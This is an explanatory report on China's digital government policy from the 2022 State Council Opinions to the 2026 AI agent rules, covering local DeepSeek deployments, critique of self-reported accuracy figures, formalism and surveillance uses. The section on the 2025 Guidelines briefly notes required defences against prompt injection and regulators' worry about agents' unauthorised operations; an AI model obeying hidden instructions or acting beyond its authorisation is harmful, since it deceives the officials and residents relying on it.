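# China's digital government policy and the use of AI in public administration

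## The State Council's 2022 plan for digital government

Digital government is the Chinese state's term for running public administration on shared data, common networks and software. For example, residents apply for permits on their phones, departments check each other's records instead of asking for paper certificates, and officials track prices or traffic through joint databases. Provinces had been building parts of this system for years, and Fujian dates its programme to 2000. In June 2022 China's cabinet, the State Council (2022), brought these efforts under one national policy, the Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Construction of Digital Government (the 2022 Opinions). Local governments that began installing AI models in early 2025 did so under this policy.

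### The bodies and their documents

The State Council directs the ministries and the governments of 31 mainland provinces, counting the autonomous regions and the four municipalities, such as Beijing, that answer directly to the central government. More than 300 prefecture-level cities are below the provinces, followed by counties and urban districts, and then townships. The local government manages each local office, while the higher-level department in the same field guides its work.

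The General Office of the State Council, the cabinet's secretariat, coordinates digital government from day to day. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and reports on the country's digital development. The National Development and Reform Commission is the planning ministry. The Communist Party has authority over all three. Its general secretary, Xi Jinping, chaired the meeting of the Party's reform commission that passed the Opinions on 19 April 2022, according to the official report translated in DigiChina's *Xi Pushes 'Digital Government,' Incentives for Researchers Before Party Reform Body* (2022). The State Council released the Opinions two months later.

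The documents these bodies issue differ in how binding they are. An administrative regulation is law. The premier signs it as a decree, and it sets out legal responsibilities. An opinion is a policy instruction in which a higher government sets aims and tasks for lower ones, which then write their own plans. A guideline explains how to do a particular task and is formally even less binding. The State Council lists the 2022 Opinions separately from the decrees in its gazette.

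A document's title is an imperfect guide to its force, though, because a superior who controls money and careers can compel compliance even when the title sounds advisory. Three months after the Opinions, the General Office of the State Council issued its *Guide to Building a National Integrated Government Big Data System* (2022), which told authorities to refuse approval and running costs to projects that did not conform. It is more common for lower governments to turn such a document into their own instructions, as Fujian did. In December 2022, the Fujian Provincial People's Government's *Overall Plan for Digital Government Reform and Construction* (2022) turned the Opinions, together with other national and provincial plans, into instructions for every city, county and provincial department.

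### Some technical terms

A large model is a general-purpose AI model, usually one that reads and writes text. Local deployment means that a government runs a copy of such a model on computers it controls, so officials' questions are not sent to the developer's service. The copy may run on the government extranet, which links government offices for unclassified work and is separate from both the public internet and classified systems. According to the General Office, the extranet had reached every county and 96.1% of townships by September 2022.

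Large models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant documents, such as the current rules on a benefit, and the model then writes its answer from them. This lowers the risk of error, but the system may still find the wrong document, or the model may misreport what a document says.

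### Problems, goals and areas of work

The State Council began the Opinions with a list of problems. Overall design was weak and institutional arrangements were incomplete. Departments had limited ability to use new technology, and data barriers persisted between them. Network security had prominent gaps, and officials needed better digital skills.

The State Council's goals for 2025 were a more complete overall design, sounder coordination, a digital government framework "basically" in place, and important progress in decision-making, social governance and public services. By 2035 it wanted a mature digital government that was coordinated, quick, intelligent, transparent and fair. It set no numerical targets for either date. Li wrote at the time, in the South China Morning Post report *China maps out digital government plan to 2035 as Beijing taps technology*, that the document "lacks details".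 This is a fair criticism of the goals but less so of the tasks, many of which are specific.

The framework has five systems: departments' capacity to carry out their functions digitally, security, rules and standards, data, and shared platforms such as clouds, networks and electronic identity. The State Council divided government functions into seven areas.

| Area | Examples of what the State Council asked for |
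|---|---|
| Economic management | Databases on the economy; early warning from big data |
| Market supervision | Risk profiles of firms; remote and sensor-based inspection |
| Social management | Online mediation; police data platforms; video surveillance; emergency command |
| Public services | A national service platform; bundled procedures; benefits without an application |
| Environmental protection | Monitoring of air, water and soil; a single map of natural resources; carbon accounting |
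| Internal administration | Data for decisions; shared office software; online tracking of approvals and enforcement |
| Government openness | A common library of policies; messages matched to those a policy concerns; a shared question-and-answer base |

A language model is well suited to some of these tasks, such as answering questions from a common base and matching people with policies. The row on social management shows that the plan concerns control as well as convenience. Li recalled that officials in Zhengzhou had used Covid-19 health codes to restrict the movement of people protesting over money lost in local banks. The State Council's safeguards in the Opinions are general: governments should protect privacy and eliminate "technological discrimination".

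### Shared building, secrets and algorithms

Several of the plan's provisions became more important once large models arrived, because the models need expensive computing and every office may want its own. The State Council told each region to build its government clouds, the pools of servers that departments share, under provincial coordination. It ruled out new special-purpose networks "in principle" and wanted existing unclassified ones moved to the extranet. It wanted pilot projects coordinated nationally, with innovations from one place reused elsewhere, and called for audits and project evaluations to prevent scattered and duplicate projects. The 2025 Guidelines on large models in government apply the same idea to AI.

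The State Council required stronger protection for state secrets, work secrets (sensitive internal information below the level of a state secret), trade secrets and personal data. It also wanted closer management of the companies that build and run government systems. A local office could breach these duties without being hacked if it pasted a draft document into a commercial chatbot, which is one reason local deployment later appealed to governments.

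The Opinions never use the term "artificial intelligence". The word "intelligent" appears often, and algorithms appear once, in the part on security, where the State Council called for security assessments of new technology and for systems to review and supervise the use of algorithms. Three months later, the General Office named AI several times in its data guide and listed language processing, automated question answering and machine translation among the tools that common platforms should offer. This suggests that officials in 2022 had not overlooked AI but saw it as one tool among many in a plan about data and systems.

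The omission still mattered because a local government that installed a large model in early 2025 could cite the Opinions as a general mandate to modernise, but would find in them no standard of accuracy, list of suitable uses, or rule on who is accountable for a wrong reply. The sentence on algorithms set a task without a deadline or a responsible body. In August 2026, Hong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Plus Government Services*, was still urging Heilongjiang province to require registration before launch, monitoring in use and outside audits for algorithms that inform administrative decisions. Hong, who works at the province's Party school, also wanted people to keep the final say wherever an automated decision affects a citizen's major interests. This newspaper essay suggests that such controls were unfinished in Heilongjiang, but a single essay cannot establish that they were missing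 across China.

### How officials' evaluations enter the plan

To carry out the plan, the State Council created a leading group headed by one of its leaders, with an office in the General Office, and told regions and ministries to set up matching arrangements. It also made digital government a regular part of governments' performance assessments. Assessors are to look at coordination, project building, data sharing, security and the effects of what a government has built. The results serve as an "important reference" when the Party evaluates leadership teams and individual officials.

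An assessment that affects officials' careers gives them a reason to act, especially where their superiors will notice. A new app or a launch date is easy to report to superiors, but it is much harder to measure whether residents get correct answers sooner. If officials respond to these incentives, they will tend to launch too many systems and maintain too few of them.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, reported in its *Research Report on Digital Government Development* (2025) that some localities focused on the "launch rate" of projects and left the finished systems unused. Others improved the interface but left the data behind it unconnected, and grassroots staff spent their time filling in forms and checking in on apps. Chinese officials call this digital formalism. In March 2025 a central office publicised three cases of formalism, at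 least one of which involved a "face project" (a project built for show) in government services. Central authorities issued rules against such practices in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Public rankings probably add to the pressure. *Expert: China's Digital Government Is Improving Year by Year* (China News Service, 2023) reported that Tsinghua University researchers scored 31 provinces and 333 cities for 2022 and ranked Shanghai first. In its own plan, Fujian's government cited an "excellent" rating for 2021 and said that people could complete more than 80% of procedures online.

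The assessments may not be the main cause. In the same document, the State Council included practical effects among the criteria and warned against building duplicate systems, so an assessor who followed the text would mark down an idle system. The think tank also blamed habit, missing coordination mechanisms and late standards. A department that cannot get another department's data may build its own database regardless of what the assessors reward. The written criteria do create the incentive, and the predicted problems have occurred, but the link between them is still an inference because none of these sources compares places where digital projects counted for more in promotions with places where they counted for less.

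Later figures can support either view. *Online Government Moves from "Accessible" to "Able to Get Things Done"* (Xiao, 2026) summarises a Tsinghua report from November 2026. The Tsinghua researchers counted 13,257 government websites, a number still falling, and 77,859 government social media accounts, after 4,292 were closed or merged in a year. They saw a move from competing on numbers to improving quality. That may be right, but closures are as easy to count as launches, and officials may be pursuing them for that reason. The researchers also based their account of AI on more than 200 cases that government departments had recommended, a sample that is likely to show the work departments are proud of and leave out failures.

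### Data sharing after the Opinions

Data barriers were the most persistent of the problems the State Council had named. In its September 2022 guide, the General Office counted 26 provincial, 257 city and 355 county data platforms. It reported that some departments had cited security needs and built their own channels for exchanging data, and that some local governments could not get back the records they had entered into ministries' systems. It planned one national platform connected to the ministries' platforms and to 32 provincial-level ones (the 31 provinces and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps). Counties were in principle not to build their own. The General Office wanted all government data to be in a common catalogue by 2025, and data-sharing requests to be generally met by then.

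Barriers to data sharing persisted after the guide was issued. Chen (2025), in the law article *Structural Governance of Government Data Sharing*, attributed them to inadequate technology, poorly suited government structures and laws that lagged behind. Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025) pointed out that governments everywhere have trouble with data silos. Chinese policymakers moved from guidance to law when the State Council (2025) issued the Regulations on Sharing of Government Data as Decree No. 809, in force from 1 August 2025. According to Guangming Daily's *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged* (2025), this was the first national administrative regulation on government data sharing. It excludes state and work secrets.

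Under the Regulations, a department may not collect data again if shared data meets its needs. Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025) reported that governments also may not, in principle, set up new exchange systems. A longer Chinese summary of the 44 articles by Xinhua (2025) added that departments may not invent extra conditions to obstruct sharing, and that higher levels of government must return data that lower levels need for their work. These rules matter for AI because a system that retrieves documents before it answers can use only those its office can access. The think tank's researchers warned that poorly integrated systems would hold back large models.

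### Whether China met the 2025 goals

Official statements on the period are favourable, but they concern plans other than the Opinions. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission's *Report on the 2025 and 2026 Plans for National Economic and Social Development* (2026) declared the 2021–25 five-year plan successfully concluded. In July the Cyberspace Administration reported that China had completed the goals and tasks of its informatisation plan for the same years (Wang, 2026, *Report Shows Continued Progress in the Informatisation of Government Services*). The informatisation plan overlaps with the Opinions but is separate from them.

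The government does not appear to have published an assessment of the Opinions' own 2025 goals, and because the goals include no figures, it would be hard to show that they were missed. The best available evidence is the think tank's account from December 2025. According to that account, every province by then had a digital plan, a leading group and an agency for government services and data, which fits the goal of better coordination, but duplicate and idle systems were still a prominent problem.

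## What local governments deployed and what they reported

Chinese governments were using large models well before 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, counted at least 56 companies with large-model products in government use by the end of 2023. Only 15 of those companies had registered their models. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) still placed the country in an "initial exploratory stage".

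The 12345 hotlines, which residents of Chinese cities call to ask their government questions or lodge complaints, were an obvious place to start using AI. Calls to Beijing's line rose from 11 million in 2020 to almost 76 million in 2022, when 88% were simple enquiries. Shenzhen had a broader programme. According to EyeShenzhen (2025), in 2024 the city released nearly 200 AI "application scenarios", the official term for uses of AI that a government wants to promote.

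### The spread of DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. A government with suitable hardware could therefore run R1 on its own cloud or on the government extranet and keep its data in-house.

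Low cost made DeepSeek attractive to local governments. Chen Geng of Guangzhou's data administration said that its open-source ecosystem lowered the threshold for provincial, city and county governments (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025, *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*). The economist Wu Yin said that DeepSeek had brought costs to an "inflection point" (Sixth Tone, *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'*).

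It also helped that DeepSeek was a Chinese company. In mid-February Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. China's main cloud companies, which already supplied many governments, added DeepSeek's models to their platforms. Nobody appears to have surveyed the governments about their reasons, so the importance of each factor is a matter of judgement.

Shenzhen was among the first local governments to deploy DeepSeek-R1. Its Longgang district connected the model to its systems in early February for more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025). The city finished installing the full model on its government cloud on 10 February, three weeks after the model's release, and opened it to all city agencies on 16 February. EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services*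 (2025) reported tests of functions, security and performance under heavy load, but did not mention testing the accuracy of the model's answers.

In the same week, Futian, another Shenzhen district, announced 70 "AI employees" covering 240 tasks. The district made them by adapting one model, R1, to the work of different departments and connecting it to a store of policies, service guides and past cases. For example, an official can upload the record of a case discussion and receive a draft administrative penalty within seconds. Each "employee" has a human guardian who is accountable for its mistakes.

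By 17 February at least eight cities had announced similar projects. Guangzhou and Hohhot had put the model on their extranets, and Hohhot planned to start with its complaint hotline. Beijing followed on 4 March with a 24-hour adviser for people registering businesses and filling in forms. Guiyang's uses included emergency dispatch, where the system can recommend first aid.

*PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reported that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March, citing a count by Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank. That would be about a fifth of China's provincial and prefecture-level governments. Thome did not explain what Zhiding meant by full deployment, which could mean anything from a chatbot on a website to a tool for an entire civil service.

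Some leaders wanted officials to use DeepSeek for more than answering questions. An Wei, the Party secretary of Zhengzhou, told officials to master models such as DeepSeek and make full use of AI in decision-making. The city's political research department gave its staff a training manual. Laibin, in Guangxi, issued similar instructions, and Foshan's Party newspaper wrote that DeepSeek could support government decisions. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* described this as the first time officials had been urged to use a specific model for decisions. The instructions show what leaders asked for but do not establish that any particular decision changed.

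### Governments' own figures

Many governments published performance figures, some within days of launch. Every figure in the table below comes from the government that runs the system.

| Government | Reported result | Starting value | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futian district | 95% of public requests sorted correctly | 70% | Not given |
| Futian district | Document review time down 90% | Not given | Not given |
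| Guangzhou | Hotline waiting time down 43% | Not given | Not given |
| Guangzhou | 97% of hotline calls directed correctly | Not given | Not given |
| Huangpu district, Guangzhou | 95% of users' intents recognised | Not given | Not given |
| Shenzhen, city assistant | Over 94% of answers correct | Not given | Not given |
| Shenzhen, city assistant | Over 92% of respondents said it helped solve their problem | Not applicable | Nearly 4,000 questionnaires |
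| Heilongjiang province | 90% of answers correct | Under 50% | Not given |

If Futian's improvement in sorting requests is real, residents should wait less and staff should spend less time passing requests between offices. A district that receives 10,000 requests a day would send 3,000 of them to the wrong place at 70% accuracy, but only 500 at 95%.

The reliability of that calculation depends on the size of the test. If Futian checked only 100 requests and found 95 correct, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 89% and 98%, which would mean between 200 and 1,100 errors a day. The rate also depends on what counts as correct, because it is easier to put a request in the right broad category than to send it to the office that can resolve it. Futian also did not specify whether the earlier 70% described human staff or older software.

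Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI governance regulations* (2025) attributed the figures to a statement that the district posted on WeChat on 15 February. R1 had been public for only 26 days, so any before-and-after comparison covered a few weeks at most. In the same statement, the district reported an 80% gain in the efficiency of assigning tasks across departments and a hundredfold gain in writing scripts for safety drills. It also reported a format-correction accuracy above 95% and an error rate below 5%, which appear to be the same result stated in two ways.

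Guangzhou upgraded its hotline with DeepSeek "and other new technologies", Jiang and colleagues reported, so the shorter waits may be partly due to the other technologies. The 43% reduction is also hard to interpret without the original waiting time, since callers would notice a fall from ten minutes to under six but not one from 20 seconds to 11.

Huangpu district launched its system in April 2025 to cover more than 2,000 services in 37 departments. Its 95% figure is for recognising a user's intent, which is an early step in answering a question. A system can correctly recognise that someone wants to register a birth and still give the wrong list of documents.

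### What the case studies add

Huangpu's figure appears in the fullest collection of evidence so far, *Research Report on the Development of Government AI Agents*, published by CAICT and Peking University in December 2025. A government AI agent uses a large model to carry out steps of a task in government software, such as filling in or checking a form. The report includes 32 case studies from a call for submissions, chosen for notable innovation and results. Companies submitted eight of them alone and another ten together with public bodies. In the preface, the researchers thank six companies for their support, and four of those companies submitted cases. The collection is therefore likely to favor successes, though this doesn't make its figures false.

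Guizhou's provincial assistant was used almost entirely to answer questions. It had answered more than 1.3 million queries in its trial period. People could also apply for 330 services by chatting with it, and it had completed nearly 700 such applications.

Separate networks may help explain this gap. The researchers said that most agents run on the internet, where residents can reach them, while the records needed for household registration or property transfers are often on a physically separate internal network, so the agent can explain the procedure but a person has to finish it.

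Shenzhen's assistant is better documented than most. It launched on 22 February 2025 and served nearly a million users. Fewer than 4,000 of them, about 0.4%, returned the questionnaire behind the 92% figure. That sample is large enough for a good estimate if Shenzhen picked respondents at random, but people who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who gave up on the assistant and telephoned instead.

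Other claims are harder to use. Baoshan district in Shanghai reported that automatic form-filling had produced 31,000 documents and saved businesses about 13 million yuan, or roughly 420 yuan a document, but did not explain the estimate. Suzhou's housing fund reported 100% satisfaction among people who had withdrawn retirement money through its assistant, but gave their number only as "several". Nanjing's police included among their results a forecast that the work of human operators would fall by more than half.

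Some governments made more modest claims. Yunnan piloted its assistant on services for disabled people and reported that it answered questions with at most 80% accuracy. Nanyang reported that its assistant's accuracy had risen from 80% to 92%, that its own staff handled 80% fewer conversations, and that cases at the city's 12345 hotline fell by only about 10%. The hotline figure is perhaps the more informative one, because people could still call the hotline if the assistant failed them.

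### Task lists and a tender

Governments also publish lists of work they want done, which show their plans in more detail than press statements do. In March 2025 the Xiamen City Data Administration published 110 proposed uses of AI from 16 city and 18 district departments, each with its requirements, expected goals and a contact. It wanted to help AI companies find customers and to grow the local industry. Most of the proposals involve using large models to find patterns and anomalies in bulk data, such as omissions in paperwork, and a few entries recommend DeepSeek.

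Shenzhen's *List of AI Application Scenarios in Government Affairs* has 50 entries, from helping with labour disputes to checking pathology slides. One tool would suggest questions to child-welfare workers during an interview and fill in the assessment form. Another would compare research proposals to catch applicants who disguise copied text as a chart. Officials expected the second tool to make approvals 60% more efficient and reduce deliberate duplicate applications by 30%. Nearly every entry describes the results expected once the system is built, so these percentages are targets.

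Shanghai set a ceiling of 65,982,500 yuan (about US$9 million) in its tender for shared government AI agents, with work running to the end of 2027. The supplier is to build 16 types of agent and eight types of knowledge base for use across departments, on top of the city's existing model platform. At least 20 departments are to take part, and the 16 districts would get access one to two years after completion. The State Council had asked for this kind of shared development in 2022.

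The acceptance targets are lower than the published success rates. Shanghai required only 80% accuracy for the contents of the knowledge bases and 80% for choosing the right agent. The measures differ, and a contract minimum is naturally lower than a result that a government chooses to advertise. Even so, a buyer with experience of these systems was unwilling, or saw no need, to demand 95%. The usage targets are also low, requiring the average user to enter only 20 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a day, or about one short sentence.

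The tender sets a ceiling price. It shows that Shanghai was prepared to pay for shared agents, but not how much the city spent or what it received.

### Surveillance

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the Xiamen list, accepted that most of the proposed uses were innocuous but objected to several, mainly from the districts, that would serve surveillance or predictive policing. These included adding AI to Sharp Eyes, a national programme of public surveillance cameras, and to patrols by automated drones. CSET had similarly criticised the models in CAICT's 2023 report because many local governments were interested in detecting and suppressing social disturbances early.

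Officials describe such uses as matters of safety, efficiency or service. On Shenzhen's list, Guangming district's propaganda department and data bureau asked for a tool to trace online rumours in images and video, explaining that AI-generated rumours are hard to recognise. They also wanted a system to predict which public concerns would attract attention, write different content for different platforms and measure the effect of the response. They presented this system as a remedy for information overload. A critic could reasonably call it a tool for managing public opinion, and both descriptions can be true.

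In one of the December 2025 cases, Shenzhen's Dapeng district reported that it had combined police video from Sharp Eyes with footage from other cameras and was already using AI to watch traffic, beaches and bus queues. The system warns officials when people remain on a beach as a typhoon approaches. It also records electric-scooter riders without helmets, which the district compared to the work of an "invisible guard", and detects government staff who play with their phones at work.

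Dapeng is a documented case of a local government using AI for surveillance, but the district described image-recognition software and did not mention DeepSeek. In March 2025 Thome found no evidence that DeepSeek's models were used for surveillance or military purposes, but thought it highly likely that they would be. Thome based this forecast on the government's record with earlier technologies and on Xi's interest in closer links between civilian and military development. Xiamen's list makes the forecast more plausible because the city sought large models and surveillance tools through the same channel, though a request for suppliers is weaker evidence than a working system.

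### The picture in late 2026

Governments continued to look for new uses for AI in 2026. In May, Huizhou published a list of 38 in six areas, including governance, and invited suppliers from around the world, according to Newsgd's *Huizhou releases global AI demand lists* (2026). The December 2025 collection remains the best inventory of the models in use. DeepSeek appears in at least 15 of its 32 cases, and nine of those combine it with Alibaba's Qwen models. Xuzhou adds a Baidu model to these two and Hangzhou adds one from ByteDance, while Nanyang uses a model from Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. Governments may well have changed models since then.

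Many of these systems run on the government's own computers, but far from all do. Inner Mongolia's assistant runs as a cloud service that Alipay maintains, while the regional government supplies the policy texts. Hubei has a separate account on a cloud that Ant Group operates. Using a company's cloud saves a government the expense of computers and engineers but makes the service more dependent on that company.

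There appears to be no public official count of provinces with shared systems. The cases and the announcements from Beijing and Shanghai suggest that at least 13 of the 31 provincial-level governments have a shared assistant or model platform. The true number is probably higher, because the cases leave out governments that did not submit one. The systems vary a good deal. Guizhou's serves five levels of government down to the village, Guangdong's helps officials with office work, and Yunnan's began with a single group of services.

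The CAICT and Peking University researchers called the use of agents early and scattered. They recommended regular evaluations and third-party audits, and wanted governments to pay more attention to how well agents work than to whether an office has one. The Tsinghua University report of November 2026 again relied on cases that departments recommended. No one appears to have released an independent evaluation of a deployed system with a published sample and a comparison with earlier performance.

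## National rules for large models in government, 2025 and 2026

Local governments installed DeepSeek in February and March 2025, months before the central government issued guidelines for large models in public offices. The central government began with a statement of support, the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (the AI Plus Opinions), published on 26 August 2025. The Opinions cover subjects from farming to foreign cooperation and include a few lines on government offices. The State Council told authorities to bring AI into government affairs "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion". It wanted services that identify precisely what people need, plan for it in advance and use AI throughout the handling of a request. Under such a system, a parent who registers a birth might receive a half-completed benefit form without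 having to look for it.

The State Council set numerical targets for AI adoption but not for safety. It wanted the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but did not explain in those targets how to measure it. Its goal for government was vaguer, that AI's role in public governance should be "significantly enhanced" by 2027. Local officials could take this as pressure to move fast or as permission to be careful. The State Council also asked for management systems that tolerate trial and error in AI applications, which perhaps supports the first reading.

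### The 2025 Guidelines and their 13 uses

On 10 October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission published detailed instructions for government, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (the 2025 Guidelines). They called the text a "basic reference" for departments at every level and promised to adjust it as practice develops. It therefore carries less formal weight than a State Council opinion, though much of it is worded as instructions, using "shall" in the English translation. It does not name DeepSeek or any other model or supplier as preferred.

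The two bodies listed 13 uses from which departments may choose.

| Area | Uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government services | Answering questions; help with paperwork; matching people and firms with policies | The system fills in part of a form, helps staff check the documents and sends reminders |
| Social governance | Inspection patrols; law enforcement; market risk | Software analyses video from drones and cameras to find faulty infrastructure or "anomalous behavior" |
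| Office work | Drafting; finding documents; assigning tasks | A model suggests wording for a document and checks its format |
| Decision support | Disaster warnings; emergency response; policy assessment; project review | A model compares public feedback and economic data with a policy's goals |

In nearly all of these uses, the model plays a supporting role. It offers "reference replies" to the public, suggestions to someone drafting a document and recommendations to an officer handling a case. The consequences of a mistake range from a badly formatted memo, which an official can fix in a minute, to a wrong recommendation in a penalty case, which may harm a business. The two bodies told departments to develop a system of categories and grades, but did not rank the 13 uses by risk themselves.

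### Who may build, and with which models

The 2025 Guidelines give each level of government a different role. Provinces, and central departments that have the means, may install computing power and models centrally and offer them to the offices below over the government extranet. Prefecture-level cities must follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower governments should "in principle" use the computing power and models of the government above them instead of building their own. The State Council had expressed a preference for reuse over duplicate building in 2022, and the Guidelines apply it to AI.

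Urban districts rank level with counties, so the rule appears to cover districts like Futian. These districts may still create applications, because the restriction applies to the underlying models and computers. The two bodies did not explain what a county should do with a model it had already installed.

The two bodies wanted each province to run one service platform and keep a single ledger of its computing power, models and datasets. Sharing should save money, and they also argued that scattered systems create security risks. They did not discuss the risk that a fault in a provincial model can affect every county that uses it, rather than just one. However, a provincial team is probably better at finding faults than a county office with no AI engineers.

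The choice of model depends on the task. For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should use only products that the market has tested and that their makers have filed with the internet regulator. This limits the choice, since most of the suppliers CAICT counted in 2023 had not registered their models. For specialised work, such as law enforcement or predicting market risk, departments may train a model on expert knowledge and their own data. Departments therefore have more freedom in the more consequential work, though they must still file algorithms and carry out security assessments where the law requires it.

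Local deployment is optional. The two bodies wanted governments to use computing power and models on the internet, provided that no secrets or sensitive information leak. An assistant hosted on a company's cloud, like Inner Mongolia's, can therefore comply. The two bodies also suggested that companies build and run systems and charge governments by use. A government would then pay little for an unused system, but the supplier would earn money from unnecessary queries.

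### The safeguards

The general principle behind the safeguards is supportive positioning, under which models assist officials and do not replace them. The two bodies did not define the term and told departments to set the methods and limits of use themselves. An official who approved every draft without reading it would comply with the wording of the rule but largely defeat its purpose.

Before launch, a department must test the algorithm, the content it generates, the application's functions, the computing environment and the data connected to the model. It must also look for and fix security weaknesses. After launch, it should monitor the system's accuracy, response times and security. The department should show users a prominent warning about the service's limits, and it must label the model's output.

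The two bodies set stricter rules for services to residents and businesses, requiring departments to have a system for reviewing content. The possible methods they listed were human review, automatic controls on text as the model produces it, and cross-checking by several models. Departments choose among these according to the task and their technical capacity.

Human review is therefore one option among several, and a resident may receive an answer that no person has seen. A chatbot that works around the clock could hardly wait for an official to approve each reply. Cross-checking between models is cheaper and may catch a false statement invented by one model, but models that read the same outdated rule will probably repeat the same mistake, so the duty to maintain the documents may matter as much as the duty to check replies. The Cyberspace Administration and its partner told departments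 to keep knowledge bases accurate and current and to record the source, type and amount of their data.

Departments must also keep logs of how applications operate and audit them regularly. The two bodies did not specify whether the auditors should be external, and did not ask departments to publish test or audit results. They wanted defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads, and against attacks that exhaust a system's computing power. Departments should report security incidents and have emergency plans.

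Some of the controls concern politics as well as accuracy. Departments must decide which questions a model should refuse, and must find and deal with "illegal and harmful information" and "sensitive content". The two bodies recommended using the news media's experience of content review to vet training data. The Party supervises China's news media, so that experience includes political censorship. Filtering helps residents when it stops a model from inventing a benefit rule, but filtering sensitive topics could also block a legitimate question about, say, a land dispute.

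Under the firmest rule, officials may not enter state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into any unclassified model, including those on the unclassified extranet. Departments should install technical "guardrails" to prevent this. The two bodies also warned that records that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret once a system combines them. Departments must manage secrecy from the choice of a model to its retirement, and those that want to use AI in classified systems must follow the national secrecy authority.

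### The clause on digital formalism

The two bodies told departments to guard against digital formalism, such as installing AI for show. They told departments to avoid chasing technical novelty, building duplicate or useless systems, building systems without prior review or later management, forcing staff to use a system, and collecting the same data repeatedly. They also cited two earlier rules, *Certain Provisions on Rectifying Formalism to Reduce the Burden on Grassroots Levels* and *Certain Opinions on Preventing and Controlling "Formalism at the Fingertips"*. The second title refers to local staff having to report and check in on phone apps.

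This clause fits the problems CAICT's researchers described, but officials may find it hard to reconcile with other instructions. A mayor whose superiors want widespread adoption by 2027 has a reason to require staff to use AI, but the two bodies ruled out "forced or ineffective usage". They did not explain how an inspector would tell a useful system from one built for show. Usage figures alone cannot show the difference, because staff who fear a bad report will log in whether or not the tool helps them.

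### What the Guidelines leave out

The 2025 Guidelines set no minimum accuracy standard, contain no penalties of their own and provide no route of appeal for a citizen who receives a wrong answer. The closest provisions are a system for collecting users' feedback to improve the model, and service agreements that set out the rights and responsibilities of the department and the user. Such an agreement could promise a correction or compensation, or state that the reply is for reference only.

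The gap matters most for advice. A resident can challenge a formal refusal under ordinary administrative law, whether or not a model helped draft it. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a resident that they do not qualify, they may never apply, leaving no refusal to challenge.

The lack of a threshold is defensible because the 13 uses are too different for a single figure. A score of 90% might be acceptable for sorting incoming mail but dangerous for emergency advice. The two bodies also called for national standards on evaluating results, technical requirements and the use of the technology, and these could set a separate figure for each use. Until a standard does so, buyers have to set their own, as Shanghai did in its tender. A department that tests its system without a pass mark can launch it whatever the result.

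### AI agents and human authorisation

The 2025 Guidelines encouraged departments to explore AI agents but contained little else about systems that act. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that the two bodies and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued opinions on agents in general on 8 May 2026. According to Tang's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026), the internet regulator was worried about privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and malfunctions.

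Government work is one of the 19 areas of use. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the three bodies proposed agents that assist with administrative approvals, advise the public at any hour and bring services to people before they ask. For the courts, they suggested agents that organise case materials, review evidence and generate legal documents. They also wanted agents for recognising abnormal behaviour, city management and public tenders. The research firm China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the lawyer Wang Xinrui thought the intended readers included governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platforms.

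The rule on human authorisation requires developers and operators to distinguish three tiers of decisions: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent does on its own and has the final say. The three bodies did not assign any government task to a tier. A government might, for example, let an agent check a form for blank fields on its own, require authorisation before it submits the form, and let only an official refuse a permit.

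They also did not settle who counts as the user. When an approval agent processes a resident's application, an official operates it. If "user" means only the official, the rule keeps a civil servant in charge but gives the applicant no right to know that an agent was involved or to have a human make the decision. The rule is much stronger if "user" also includes the applicant. The passage covers agents of all kinds, from shopping assistants to factory software, and works best where the person giving the instructions also bears the consequences.

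Limiting AI to a supporting role is also harder with agents. In December 2025, CAICT and Peking University defined a government agent as a system able to perceive its surroundings, make decisions independently, use tools and carry out tasks. This definition fits a supporting role if the agent chooses the steps and an official decides the outcome, but the steps can determine the outcome, for instance when the agent chooses which records the official sees.

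For sensitive sectors, the three bodies gave regulators the power to decide where agents may operate and to require filing, testing and product recalls. Geopolitechs expects government approval agents to face these stricter controls. That is plausible, but the three bodies did not list the sensitive sectors. They supported mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but did not include government services.

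### The State Council's 2026 texts and the urban governance opinions

On 29 June 2026, a State Council executive meeting again discussed AI and called for better rules on testing and certification and for safety regulation graded by risk, Xinhua reported. It did not single out government use. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 also called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy. A law could add the penalties and rights that the 2025 Guidelines lack.

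In October the General Office of the State Council issued opinions on AI and employment, document Guobanfa [2026] No. 29. They deal mainly with protecting and creating jobs, but Xinhua reported that the General Office also wanted AI to help carry out employment policy and improve services for job seekers.

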